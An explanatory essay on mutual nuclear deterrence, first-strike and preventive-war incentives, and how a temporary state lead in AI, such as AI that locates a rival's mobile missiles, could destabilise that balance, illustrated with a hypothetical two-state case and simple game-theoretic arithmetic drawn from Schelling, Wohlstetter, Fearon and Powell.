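# Mutual deterrence, AI and the pressure to strike first

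## How mutual deterrence works and when striking first could pay

Mutual deterrence is a relation between two hostile states in which each refrains from attacking because it expects the harm from the other's response to outweigh anything it could gain. The idea is older than nuclear weapons. Winston Churchill told the House of Commons in November 1934 that if two powers had a method of war that could do equal and hideous damage to each other, probably neither would use it. Since 1945 strategists have applied the idea mainly to nuclear weapons, which do the most damage and are the hardest to defend against.

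Mutual deterrence depends on what each side's weapons could still do after an attack. New technology can change that, and artificial intelligence (AI) may be the latest to do so. A state with a lead in AI of a few years, or a few months, might use it to find its rival's weapons or block the rival's retaliation. Even if it did neither, the rival might fear that it could. Leaders who believe a first strike would succeed could start a war even if they are wrong.

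### Punishment, denial and the power to hurt

A state can deter an attack in two ways. Deterrence by punishment threatens the attacker with harm afterwards, whether or not the attack succeeds. Deterrence by denial makes the attack likely to fail, for instance by burying missiles under concrete or shooting down incoming bombers. Nuclear deterrence between large powers has rested mostly on punishment, since neither side could count on stopping the other's missiles.

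In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his book *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished brute force from the power to hurt, which is the kind of force used in punishment. Brute force takes or holds something, and it works if it is stronger than whatever opposes it. The power to hurt works by influencing the victim's choices, and it works best when held in reserve. Killing a hundred million people in revenge would not stop a Soviet attack that had already happened, but the prospect of those deaths could deter Soviet leaders from attacking. Schelling added that the threat must come with an assurance, perhaps unspoken, that a state which holds back will be spared, because a government that expects an attack whatever it does loses its reason for restraint.

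Nuclear weapons also let a state devastate an enemy's population without first defeating its army. In the First World War, the German army could not decisively harm French civilians until it had beaten the French and Allied troops in front of it. Victory was then what Schelling called "the price of admission" to hurting a nation. A nuclear missile flies over the army, so even a state that is losing the war can do unbearable harm.

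In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that North Korea's nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion, provided that enough of them would survive a first strike. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Before 1945, such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it.

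A *first strike* is an attack meant to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces before the opponent can use them. A state has a *second-strike capability* if it can absorb such an attack and still retaliate with unacceptable damage. When both sides have this capability, deterrence can be stable because striking first would not protect the attacker's population from retaliation. Neither government needs to rush to launch, because it could still retaliate after being attacked.

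Schelling presented this only as a possibility. He contrasted it with two gunfighters in a Western town. Each can kill the other, but only the slower one dies. If nuclear weapons are good at destroying other nuclear weapons, they are ideal for starting a war.

Strategists call attacks on an opponent's weapons and command systems, rather than its cities, *counterforce*. There is a humane argument for it. In June 1962 the US Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, proposed that in a general war American forces should aim mainly at the enemy's military forces, which would give the enemy a strong incentive to spare American cities. Schelling thought this a sensible way to think about war, but pointed out that it kept the enemy's cities as hostages. Counterforce also serves *damage limitation*, which means reducing the harm an opponent's retaliation can do by destroying weapons beforehand or intercepting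 them in flight. But a force that can limit damage in a war someone else starts is also useful for starting one, and the opponent has to plan for both uses.

### Why owning the weapons is not enough

In the late 1950s many Western politicians and writers thought that the nuclear balance would stay stable on its own. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer had compared two nuclear powers to two scorpions in a bottle. Albert Wohlstetter challenged this confidence in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), an essay published by the research organisation RAND. He argued that to deter an attack, a state must be able to strike back after suffering one, and that the number of weapons it has beforehand is a poor measure of that ability.

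Wohlstetter took his example from the journalist Richard Rovere, who imagined the Russians with ten thousand warheads and a missile for each, and the Americans with ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Rovere thought that only an insane adventurer would attack even then, because ten hydrogen bombs would be terrible enough to deter anyone else. Wohlstetter replied that Rovere had assumed the bombs would arrive. Even if the bombers were kept at ten separate places, in shelters that could withstand anything outside the bomb crater, each would have only about a one in a million chance of surviving the attack aimed at it. Any bombers already in the air would have to fly through an alert air defence.

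Wohlstetter listed six hurdles that a retaliatory force must clear:

- operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without disastrous accidents or false alarms;
- survive the enemy's attack;
- make the decision to retaliate, and communicate it;
- reach enemy territory with enough fuel for the mission;
- get through fighters and missile defences;
- destroy the target in spite of shelters and evacuation.

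A weapon has to clear every hurdle, so the chances multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that each weapon has an independent 80 percent chance of clearing each of the five wartime hurdles. Out of a hundred weapons, about thirty-three would clear all five. If the enemy learns to find the weapons, so that their chance of surviving the attack drops to 10 percent and the other chances stay the same, the number falls to about four. A technical advance at a single hurdle can therefore make a large arsenal ineffective.

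Improving a force at one hurdle often weakens it at another. Wohlstetter noted that submarines hide well but are hard to send orders to once the enemy has jammed communications or destroyed the command centres. Small missiles are easy to disperse but carry fewer decoys for getting past defences. Spreading bombers over more bases is expensive, and a missile costing perhaps sixteen million dollars could destroy a squadron that cost half a billion over five years. Even after allowing for missiles that failed or missed, Wohlstetter put the cost ratio at about ten to one in the attacker's favour.

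He concluded that the United States might lack the power to deter at critical moments in the 1960s. No Soviet attack came, but that alone does not show whether he misjudged the danger or whether the effort he demanded removed it. His way of posing the problem has outlasted the forecast. Deterrence, he wrote, is "a matter of comparative risks". However dreadful a nuclear war would be, a government also asks whether striking is more dangerous than holding back. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and had recovered. If its leaders thought a surprise attack could keep their losses well below that figure, and if the alternative was defeat in a smaller war, revolt spreading through their satellite states or an American attack, striking first might look like the smaller risk.

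A line of algebra makes the comparison exact. Let *F* be the loss a government expects if it strikes first, *S* its loss if the enemy does, and *N* its loss if no attack comes. Let *p* be the probability, as that government sees it, that the enemy will attack if it waits. Striking first then looks better when

*F* < *p* × *S* + (1 − *p*) × *N*.

Set *S* at 100 and *N* at 0. If the enemy has a strong second-strike force, *F* might be 90, and a government would have to be more than 90 percent sure of an attack before striking made sense. If new technology cuts *F* to 20, a 20 percent fear is enough. Make peace itself painful, by raising *N* to 10, and the threshold drops to about 11 percent. All four quantities are estimates in the minds of leaders, who may be badly wrong about any of them. (The estimates on the two sides can also feed each other, which Schelling modelled separately.)

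### Stability in a crisis, and the timing of an attack

*Crisis stability* means that neither side gains by striking first during a confrontation, and *arms-race stability* means that neither side has an incentive to build up its nuclear forces. Kurita, in *Revisiting Strategic Stability*, uses "strategic stability" to mean both conditions together. Edward Warner, an American arms-control negotiator, described this as the narrowest of the term's three common meanings, in remarks reported by the Carnegie Endowment (2013).

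An arms race and an incentive to strike first can exist separately. Rivals who keep launching new submarines that nobody can find are in an arms race, but neither gains a reason to shoot first. If they froze their arsenals with every missile sitting in the open, the race would be over, but a crisis would be very dangerous. Missile defence is the classic example of something that worsens both problems. The preamble to the 1972 treaty limiting such defences, which Russia in Global Affairs quotes, stated that limits would help to curb the race in offensive arms and reduce the risk of nuclear war. A defence that could not stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles that survived a first strike. The rival therefore builds more missiles, and in a crisis worries more about being hit first.

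Politicians often confuse two kinds of attack made out of fear. *Striking First*, a 2006 RAND study, distinguishes them by what the attacker hopes to gain. In a *preemptive attack*, the attacker believes an enemy is about to strike and wants to strike first. In a *preventive attack*, the attacker expects the balance of power to get worse and wants to fight before it does.

Israel's attack on Egypt and Syria in 1967 is the standard example of preemption and, according to the study, arguably the only unambiguous preemptive war in a century. Germany in 1914 shows the preventive motive. Its leaders thought a great war was inevitable and expected industrial growth to make Russia too strong to beat within a few years. They overestimated that growth, but their forecast pushed them towards war just as a correct one would have.

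A leader considering preemption has to judge what the enemy intends to do within days, while one considering prevention has to forecast what the enemy will be able to do years from now. International law accepts genuine preemption as self-defence but usually rejects prevention, which gives governments a reason to call preventive attacks preemptive. The American and British governments called the 2003 invasion of Iraq preemptive, but *Striking First* classifies it as preventive. A single case can involve both motives. In July 1914, Germany, Russia and France also wanted to move before their enemies did, because they believed that attackers had the advantage.

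### What a temporary lead tempts each side to do

Much of the current worry concerns a lead in *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Definitions vary, and Kreps and colleagues let each contributor to their edited volume choose one. Fearon uses the term for everything from current machine learning to hypothetical systems far beyond human ability, so that his conclusions apply across that range. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, reserves it for AI that can also improve itself and create new applications without human help. Enthusiasts expect self-improvement to bring explosive growth and, soon afterwards, new military power, so his definition already includes the prospect of a sudden lead. Two authors who disagree about whether AGI endangers the nuclear balance may therefore have different systems in mind.

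Any temporary lead, whether in AGI or a narrower capability, creates three temptations to strike first. The leader may strike while its lead lasts, the rival may strike before the lead matures, and either may strike in a crisis because it fears that the other will.

In a hypothetical case, two hostile states, Arva and Belmor, each have a hundred nuclear missiles on lorries, and each would find twenty warheads hitting its cities unbearable. A surprise attack today would leave the other side with forty missiles, so neither side attacks. Arva is now training an AI system to track lorries in satellite pictures. In a year it should work well enough that only three of Belmor's missiles would survive a strike. Belmor will then need two more years to hide its missiles properly.

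Some of Arva's generals want to use those two years, because afterwards Belmor will be safe again and may have its own tracking system. Belmor's generals know the same timeline and want to bomb Arva's computing centre now. That would risk a war with a nuclear power, but Belmor currently has forty missiles that Arva cannot find, and in a year it will have only three that Arva cannot find. Arva can promise never to exploit its lead, but nothing would force it to keep that promise once the system worked. Bargaining theorists call this a commitment problem.

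Suppose that both governments resist, the system goes into service, and shots are fired on the border. Belmor sends its lorries out of their garages as a precaution. Arva sees them move but cannot tell whether Belmor is taking a precaution or preparing to launch. Belmor guesses that Arva may suspect a launch, and so feels *use-it-or-lose-it pressure*, the incentive to fire vulnerable weapons before an expected attack destroys them. Arva guesses that Belmor feels this pressure. Either government may now fire first, even though neither wanted a war.

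If the tracking system did not work, forty missiles would survive after all. Arva's leaders, if they knew this, would have no lead to exploit. But Belmor's leaders would not know it, so they would still have reason to bomb the computing centre and, in the border crisis, to fire early. Arva would therefore still have to fear them.

Striking to prevent a lead from maturing is plainly preventive, and the exchange on the border would be preemptive. An early strike by Arva is harder to classify. It would be preventive if Arva feared what Belmor would do once it caught up. If Arva merely saw a chance to subdue a weak neighbour, *Striking First* would classify the strike as opportunistic aggression, which is neither preventive nor preemptive.

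These temptations need not be equally strong. In Kreps and colleagues, Mueller treats preventive attack as the path to war most relevant to an AGI race, whether by the trailing state or by a leading state trying to keep its advantage. But he doubts that the trailing state must think this way, since China might be content to let American firms reach AGI first, then copy their work and put it to better use. Fearon offers as a guess that a leading state that believed its first-strike prospects had improved would probably not launch a planned attack in the short run, because such a complex operation cannot be tested and few political aims would justify the risk. He thinks the more likely danger comes from two frightened governments in an intense crisis or at the start of a war.

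## Fear of surprise attack in a crisis

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two governments that both prefer peace could reason their way into a nuclear war. He gave the example of a householder who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but either may shoot because he expects the other to shoot, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Schelling concluded that the governments could reason their way into war, but in a different way from the one the burglar story suggests.

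### When waiting looks more dangerous than striking

Wohlstetter's comparison of risks comes down to a single ratio if peace counts as zero loss. Let *D1* be a government's loss if it strikes first, and *D2* its larger loss if the enemy does. If the government thinks that the enemy will attack with probability *q*, waiting costs *q* × *D2* on average, so striking first looks better when

*q* > *D1*/*D2*.

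Suppose a country would lose 100 million people if the enemy struck first. At a ratio of 0.95, it would still lose 95 million by striking first, so its leaders would have to be almost certain of an attack to justify doing so. At 0.3, it would lose 30 million, and they would only have to think an attack slightly more than 30 percent likely. Leaders could then believe peace was more than twice as likely as war and still decide to attack.

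Hidden submarines and other secure retaliatory forces keep the ratio near one, because surprise then saves few lives.

Large numbers of missiles can have the same effect. Schelling imagined a country that needs about 100 surviving missiles to punish an attacker, when each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If the country has 200 missiles, the attacker must fire slightly more than 200. If it has 400, the attacker must destroy three-quarters of them, which takes two shots at each and more than 800 missiles in total. If it has 800, the attacker needs more than 2,400. Quadrupling the defender's force therefore multiplies the number of missiles the attacker needs by twelve. But this example assumes that the attacker knows where every missile is. When the missiles are hidden, the attacker's main difficulty is finding them, and an AI system that found them would lower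 *D1* for its owner.

Both sides need a high ratio. If Arva's ratio is 0.95 and Belmor's is 0.3, Arva has almost no reason of its own to strike first, but it has to worry that Belmor might.

### Whether fear multiplies

So far *q* has been a fixed number, but in a real crisis it depends on what the enemy fears, which in turn depends on what the enemy thinks its opponent fears. Schelling first tried to describe this as an endless series: the chance that the other side wants to attack, the chance that it thinks we want to, the chance that it thinks we think it wants to, and so on. He gave this up because no term could be derived from the ones before it, so each had to be guessed separately.

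He then gave each side a basic probability of attacking when it should not, whether through madness, an accident or a hidden preference for war. Both sides know both probabilities. Peace scores 1 for each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. If both basic probabilities are 20 percent, deciding to hold back yields an average of 0.64 and deciding to attack yields 0.4, so both sides hold back. If both are 80 percent, the averages are 0.04 for holding back and 0.1 for attacking, so both sides attack. Each then gets 0, slightly less than if both had held back. When the two probabilities are equal, the switch from holding back to attacking comes at 50 percent.

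In this game, mutual fear either adds nothing to the original danger or leads to war at once, with no gradual spiral. If both sides' basic probabilities are below 50 percent, each can see that the other has no reason to strike in self-defence. If either is above 50 percent, war follows. For example, if one side's basic probability is 80 percent and the other's is 20 percent, the safer side attacks to protect itself, and the dangerous side, foreseeing this, attacks too.

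Schelling found a spiral of fear when he allowed for people being nervous. If fright makes a householder more likely to shoot, a burglar who sees this becomes more frightened himself. That frightens the householder further, and the danger grows without either of them deciding anything.

He found the same effect among calm officials who rely on imperfect warning. A radar crew can mistake a seagull for a bomber or a bomber for a seagull. If their government demands less evidence before it retaliates, it will miss fewer real attacks but launch more often on false alarms. A government that thinks an attack has become more likely has good reason to accept more false alarms. That makes it more dangerous to its rival, which then has good reason to do the same.

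How much the two sides' fear of each other raises the chance of attack depends on how strongly each reacts. Suppose, with invented figures, that an incident adds ten percentage points to the chance that Arva will attack Belmor by mistake. If each side raises its own chance of attacking by half a point for every point added on the other side, Arva's chance ends up about 13 points higher and Belmor's about 7. If each reacts by nine-tenths of a point, the increases are about 53 and 47 points. In Schelling's equations, the increases level off only if the product of the two reaction rates is less than one.

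The threshold then determines whether the extra danger remains accidental. At 53 and 47 percent, two governments with ratios of 0.95 would still do better to wait, but if their ratios were 0.3, either would now have reason to attack on purpose.

Schelling concluded from this that if two equally dangerous rivals had to have identical warning systems, both would be safer with none, because the false alarms would stop. But the rivals would struggle to enforce an agreement to be cautious. Inspectors could not check what standard of evidence a government would apply in an emergency, because that standard is mostly an instruction about future conduct.

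### What the threshold leaves out

The formula assumes that a government decides as one person and has settled estimates of its losses. It also assumes that *D1* is the same whether or not the enemy is about to fire. But a government that strikes because it expects an attack may find that the enemy's missiles have already been launched, and leaders who fear this have less to gain by striking. If a simultaneous exchange would cause losses of *B*, the level of suspicion needed to strike first rises to *D1*/(*D1* + *D2* − *B*). With losses of 30 million for striking first, 100 million for being struck and 65 million for a simultaneous exchange, it rises from 30 to about 46 percent.

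A bigger omission is that the government can only attack or wait, whereas a state in a real crisis can also back down. It might withdraw its troops or accept the enemy's terms, and almost any government would prefer that to losing 30 million people. The political scientist Robert Powell (1989) argued in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* that theorists had paid too much attention to first-strike advantages. He analysed games in which striking first carries an advantage and yet nobody ever does it. If both governments would sooner concede than strike, and each knows this about the other, neither has much reason to fear a deliberate attack, so mutual fear does not start to build.

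The same arithmetic applies to conceding. If *C* is the harm from conceding and *r* is the chance that the enemy attacks anyway, conceding beats striking as long as *C* + *r* × *D2* is smaller than *D1*. If a humiliating retreat is as bad as losing 5 million people, a government with a *D1* of 95 million should concede unless the chance of being attacked afterwards is above 90 percent. With a *D1* of 30 million, the limit is 25 percent. Backing down is therefore most useful where forces are already secure and least useful where a first strike looks promising, because even a modest doubt about the enemy's restraint can then make striking look better.

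Additional nuclear powers make the problem harder. *Stability and the lack of control* (Powell, 2009) finds that the probability of a general nuclear exchange is zero for a defined class of two-power games. With *M* powers, a crisis is still completely stable if each would strike only if it thought the probability of war was above (*M* − 1)/*M*, which is two-thirds for three powers and four-fifths for five. A threshold of 0.95 easily meets this condition in both cases, while a threshold of 0.3 meets it in neither. If the condition isn't met, this result no longer guarantees stability, but war won't necessarily follow.

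Leaders may also refuse to back down because they hope that the other side will. Schelling recommended exploiting that hope. In *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, the historian Francis Gavin (2026) describes a memo that Schelling wrote in July 1961, when the Soviet Union was threatening the Western position in Berlin. The memo, which reached President Kennedy, recommended that any use of nuclear weapons should aim to increase Soviet leaders' sense of risk, with the destruction of targets as a side effect. Paul Nitze, a senior defence official, thought this was foolish. He thought that if the Americans used three weapons, the Soviets might use six and the Americans twelve, until somebody decided to use the advantage for a first strike.

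Powell's objection defeats the simple claim that a first-strike advantage produces war by itself. Two frightened governments must also have a reason not to settle, such as a concession that would bring down the regime or a belief that the attack is already under way. The objection barely applies to mistaken launches, since nobody chooses those. So the spiral remains a danger mainly for states that have vulnerable forces, poor warning and a dispute they cannot accept losing.

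### How often fear has started a war

Few wars have been preemptive, though many would be expected if the pressure to preempt were strong. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter counted a war as preemptive if it broke out mainly because the attacker expected to be attacked in the near future. He found three among the dozens of wars between states since 1816: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and Israel's attack in June 1967. He thought other motives mattered even in those. *Striking First* is stricter and counts only one unambiguous case in a century.

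The July 1914 crisis has had the most influence on the theory. Germany's war plan depended on beating France before Russia could fully mobilise its army. When Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July, German generals began losing time they needed for the plan, and Germany declared war on Russia two days later. Strategists of Schelling's generation concluded from this that military timetables can draw governments into a war that none of them wants.

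Gavin considers this a distorted reading, and reports that most historians now see the war as the result of deliberate political choices. German leaders wanted Russia to mobilise first so that it would look like the aggressor, and a government ruled by the fear of moving second would not have waited. But the mobilisation timetables did shorten the last days of diplomacy, and the Germans who chose war did so partly because they expected their position to worsen if they delayed. July 1914 is better evidence that military pressure can speed up a political decision to go to war than that it can cause a war without one.

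The Chinese case is closer to the definition. As American-led forces advanced through North Korea towards the Chinese border in the autumn of 1950, leaders in Beijing feared that China would be attacked next and sent their army across the Yalu River. They also wanted to save a communist neighbour, a motive separate from the fear of attack.

The June 1967 war fits the model best. In May, President Nasser of Egypt moved troops into the Sinai, told United Nations peacekeepers to leave and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. On 5 June Israeli aircraft attacked Egypt's airfields and within hours destroyed most of its air force on the ground. Planes parked in the open are extremely vulnerable, so whoever struck first could expect to lose far less than whoever waited. Historians still dispute whether Nasser intended to attack. Israeli ministers had to act on what they believed he intended,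 and if the ratio was low enough, they did not need to be sure that he would attack.

Yet Israel had held off for almost two weeks after Nasser closed the straits, partly to find out how Washington would react. Reiter argued that preemptive wars are rare largely because a state that shoots first looks like the aggressor and may lose the allies it needs. In October 1973 Israel's leaders learned hours beforehand that Egypt and Syria were about to attack. Prime Minister Golda Meir refused to let the air force strike first because she feared losing American support. She was almost certain that an attack was coming, so by the formula she should have struck first. The formula doesn't account for an ally's reaction unless somebody adds it to *D1*.

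Bargaining theory gives another reason to expect few such wars. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* explains that a first-strike advantage makes war unavoidable only if it outweighs the costs of fighting, which it rarely does. For example, two equal states might dispute something worth 100, when a war would cost each of them 20. If striking first raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent, each could expect 40 from starting a war, and any division that gives both at least 40 will keep the peace. If striking first raises the chance to 75 percent, each could expect 55, and no division of 100 can give both that much. A smaller advantage still narrows the range of acceptable deals, which makes talks more likely to fail for some other reason. Reiter's method would not classify the resulting war as preemptive, so his count may understate how much first-strike advantages have mattered.

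Gavin argues that true surprise attacks, with no political quarrel leading up to them, are extremely rare. Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 surprised the American navy, but it came after the United States had spent months demanding that Japan give up its holdings in China and its gains in South-East Asia. Both governments understood that war was likely. This is a good reason to doubt that two states at peace would suddenly attack each other because of the design of their missiles, but it is less reassuring about a crisis, when the quarrel already exists.

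Nearly all of this evidence comes from wars fought without nuclear weapons. None of Reiter's three cases involved nuclear arsenals on both sides. The prospect of retaliation against cities raises *D1* far above anything Israel faced in 1967, which should make preemption rarer still. But missiles arrive in minutes, while the Russian army of 1914 needed weeks to assemble, so a government has less time to consult an ally or offer a concession.

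The absence of nuclear war since 1945 cannot settle the matter either, because there have been few severe crises. If there had been ten, each with a 10 percent chance of ending in nuclear war, the world would still have had about a one in three chance of getting through them all. For most of that time, the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, also had forces that could survive an attack. Their restraint is therefore evidence of how governments behave when the ratio is near one, but much weaker evidence of how they would behave at 0.3.

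## Why a shift in power can make war now look better than war later

A government that expects no attack may still have reason to start a war if it expects the terms of peace to get worse. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, thought that this preventive motive had mattered more in history than the fear of being attacked first. But he found the usual explanation of it incomplete. War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments that agree on how a war would probably end could both do better by settling on similar terms without fighting. A rising state also has good reason to avoid an attack while it is still weak, and it should be able to do so by offering its rival concessions.

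### A promise that the rising state cannot make

Fearon's answer was the commitment problem, which Arva already faced over its missile-tracking system. Arva could offer Belmor twenty years of generous terms, which Belmor would prefer to a war. But nothing could hold Arva to the deal once it was strong enough to demand more. Both governments know this from the start, so Belmor compares a war today with the peace Arva will be able to impose later.

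This can happen even if neither side is greedy or mistaken. In Fearon's argument, each government knows the other's strength and motives perfectly. Even if Belmor never expects Arva to attack, it fears the peace it would have to accept later. Fearon's example was Iraq's seizure of Kuwait in 1990, which worried the US government because of Iraq's future hold over oil supplies, though nobody expected Iraq to invade the United States.

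Some disputes seem to leave no room for a bargain, for instance when two states both want sole control of something they cannot divide. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that even then the obstacle is commitment. If each side had an even chance of winning a war, both would do better to toss a coin, which offers the same odds without the destruction. But the loser of the toss would still have an army and no reason to honour the result.

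### How large the shift has to be

Fearon put the argument into a repeated bargaining model. With invented numbers, and Belmor as the declining state, the assumptions are these:

- Arva and Belmor divide a prize worth 1 in every period, for ever.
- Each government values the next period's gains at 0.9 of this period's, so the whole future prize is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10.
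- A war ends the bargaining, and the winner takes the whole prize from then on.
- Belmor would win a war today with probability 0.5. In the next period its chance drops to *p* and stays there.
- A war costs Belmor 2, whenever it fights and whether it wins or loses.
- In each period Arva proposes a division, and Belmor either accepts it or fights.
- Both governments know all these numbers, care only about average results and cannot bind themselves to future behaviour.

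Fighting now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3 to Belmor. If it waits, the most Arva can give it in the current period is the whole prize, worth 1. From the next period on, Arva has no reason to offer more than Belmor could get by fighting at that point, which is 10*p* − 2. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + 0.9 × (10*p* − 2) = 9*p* − 0.8.

This is less than 3 whenever *p* is below about 0.42. Belmor attacks, in other words, if it expects its chance of winning to fall by more than about 0.08. (The formula holds as long as *p* is at least 0.2. Below that, fighting later would be worse than giving in, so the later peace is worth nothing to Belmor and waiting is worth 1.)

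Suppose Belmor's chance of winning a war is about to drop from 50 to 30 percent. To prevent an attack, Arva would have to hand over 2.1 units immediately, but only one unit is available. If the same drop takes four periods, at five percentage points each, Arva can prevent the war. It gives Belmor 75, 70, 65 and 60 percent of the prize in those four periods and 10 percent ever after. The total is worth 3 units to Belmor today, the same as fighting. This is why Powell stressed shifts that are both large and rapid. In his general condition, bargaining fails when the shift in a single period is larger than what the two sides together save by avoiding war.

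The figure of 0.08 depends heavily on who sets the terms of the later peace. Fearon let the rising state set them. In Powell's version of the model, the declining state makes the offers, so it keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting. If Arva would also lose 2 by fighting, Belmor could then expect 10*p* + 2 from the later peace, and would attack only if its chance of winning was about to fall from 50 percent to roughly 2 percent. Real negotiations presumably fall between these extremes. The danger of an attack therefore depends on how much the rising state would demand, as well as on how much stronger it becomes.

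### What a higher cost of war changes

Raising the cost of war makes little difference at first. If war cost Belmor nothing, a fall of just under 6 percentage points would be enough to make it attack. At a cost of 3, it would take a fall of about 9 points. A higher cost makes Belmor less willing to fight today, but it would also make Belmor less willing to fight later, so Arva could then offer it less.

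If war costs more than 4, Belmor never attacks, even if it expects to have no chance of winning a war in future. Attacking today is then worth less than 1 to Belmor, and Arva can beat that by giving up the prize for a single period. The later peace is never worth less than zero to Belmor, because it can always give in instead of fighting.

This looks reassuring for nuclear-armed opponents. War losses of 4 equal 40 percent of the prize's future value, and in most disputes the loss of several cities would far exceed that. Two states that can each absorb an attack and still retaliate should not fight a deliberate war merely because one is gaining on the other.

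But the limit rises with the stakes. If the prize were worth 10 a period, the damage from war would have to exceed 40 to rule out an attack. A government that expects to lose its independence has much more at stake than one that expects to lose influence over a neighbour. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure its rivals about advanced AI, accepts that a rival might risk nuclear war to avoid a threat to its survival.

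A limited attack might also bring only a small chance of nuclear retaliation. Suppose Belmor would lose 100 in a nuclear war. If an attack has a 5 percent chance of leading to one, the average loss is 5, which is too high for the attack to be worthwhile. At 2 percent, the average loss is 2, and the original calculation applies again.

At costs above 5, fighting is worse for Belmor than losing the whole prize, so the model implies that Arva could demand all of it today and Belmor would agree. Nuclear powers do not give in to each other like this. They can raise the risk of war step by step, as Schelling recommended over Berlin, whereas Belmor can only fight or accept. The model is therefore better at explaining why a nuclear power would avoid a deliberate preventive war than at predicting what that power would do instead.

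### When the lead is temporary

If Belmor is going to catch up, Arva is the state about to decline. Suppose that Arva would win a war with probability 0.8 while its lead lasts and 0.5 afterwards, and that a war would inflict losses of 2 on each side. Attacking during the lead is worth 6 to Arva. Waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7 if Belmor drives a hard bargain after catching up, so Arva attacks. Only losses above 7, rather than above 4, would rule out an attack completely, because a state with better odds has more to gain from fighting. An AI system that found Belmor's missiles would strengthen Arva's incentive to attack, since it would both improve Arva's odds and reduce its losses from retaliation.

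Belmor can work this out too. Suppose Arva's lead is one period away and Belmor's chance of winning is still 0.5. If Belmor expects Arva to attack as soon as the lead arrives, that later war is worth 0.2 × 10 − 2 = 0 to Belmor. Waiting is then worth at most 1, while attacking now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3.

Now suppose Belmor were certain that Arva would never attack. Arva might still take the whole prize while it led, and Belmor might get back only what it could win by fighting, worth 3, once it caught up. Even then, waiting would be worth about 3.4 if the lead lasted one period and 3.2 if it lasted two, so Belmor would wait. If the lead lasted three periods, waiting would be worth just under 3. A short lead is therefore dangerous mainly because the weaker side fears an attack, and much less because of the bad bargains it would have to accept in the meantime.

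Patell and Guest draw a hopeful conclusion from a similar idea. They argue that if rivals expect an American lead in AI to be temporary, American promises of restraint need to be believable only until the strategic situation changes. This holds only if the leader cannot make its advantage permanent. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a more pessimistic essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to a state close to building superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and argues that there is a significant risk of war beforehand. If Belmor thinks the lead will end all later bargaining, the prospect of catching up gives it no reason to wait.

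### Windows of opportunity and vulnerability

Strategists use the term *window of opportunity* for a fading chance to win and *window of vulnerability* for a growing exposure to attack or pressure. Arva has a window of opportunity while its lead lasts, and Belmor faces a window of vulnerability as Arva's lead approaches.

In his 2018 lecture notes, *Military Power and the Causes of War*, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera argues that windows do damage even when nobody decides to attack. A declining state may take more risks in diplomacy, because a war now would not be such a bad outcome for it. It may also rush negotiations to finish before its power fades, which leaves less time to reach an agreement or to warn the other side what it would fight over. The rising state may think its new strength entitles it to more status and a wider sphere of influence, and start making demands before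 it is safe to do so.

Van Evera also thinks that windows are "common in perception, rare in reality", and in *Causes of War* (1999) he blamed such misperceptions for many modern wars. He quotes the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck, who compared preventive war to suicide from fear of death. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor as saying that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. This is compatible with Van Evera's view, because Taylor was describing why governments fought, while Van Evera was asking whether they had judged the balance of power correctly. A government can fight for preventive reasons and be wrong about the trend, as German leaders were about Russia in 1914.

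The rising state may not realise that it is at risk of attack. Van Evera suggests that states seldom see themselves as threats, and so seldom expect others to fear them. If Arva's leaders think their AI programme is harmless, they will see no reason to offer the concessions that would keep Belmor from attacking.

### When the rival cannot see the investment

Fearon's and Powell's preventive-war models take the coming shift as given and known to both sides. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, pointed out that most large and rapid shifts come from military investments, which a government chooses to make and may try to hide. In their model, peace holds if a state's rival can see every investment, because the rival's threat to attack before the weapon is ready deters the state from starting. If the investment might stay hidden, the state may be tempted to build the weapon in secret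 and present its rival with the finished result. The rival knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence that a programme exists.

A simplified calculation shows that the larger the coming shift in power, the less sure a state needs to be that its rival has a secret programme before it should attack. Suppose that Arva and Belmor now share the prize equally, which is worth 5 to each over time, and that attacking is still worth 3 to Belmor. If Arva has a secret programme that will cut Belmor's chance of winning to 20 percent in the next period, Belmor will get its half share today and nothing afterwards. Belmor should attack if it thinks the programme is more than about 44 percent likely to exist. If the programme would cut its chance of winning only to 40 percent, Belmor should hold back until it is about 74 percent sure.

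Say that Belmor starts out 50 percent sure of the more dangerous programme, and its spies find nothing. If they would have found a real programme 80 percent of the time, Belmor's suspicion drops to 17 percent and it waits. If they would have found one only 10 percent of the time, its suspicion drops to 47 percent and it attacks, even though Arva is more likely than not to be innocent. An easier attack lowers the standard of proof further. If attacking were worth 4 instead of 3, a suspicion of just over 22 percent would be enough. (Debs and Monteiro let the investing state weigh the risk of getting caught, whereas this sketch simply fixes the initial suspicion at 50 percent.)

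AI makes both parts of the estimate difficult. A satellite can photograph a computing centre, but the picture will not show whether the software inside can track missile lorries. Because the same computers can serve hospitals, banks and armies, a rival that finds the investment learns little about its military effect.

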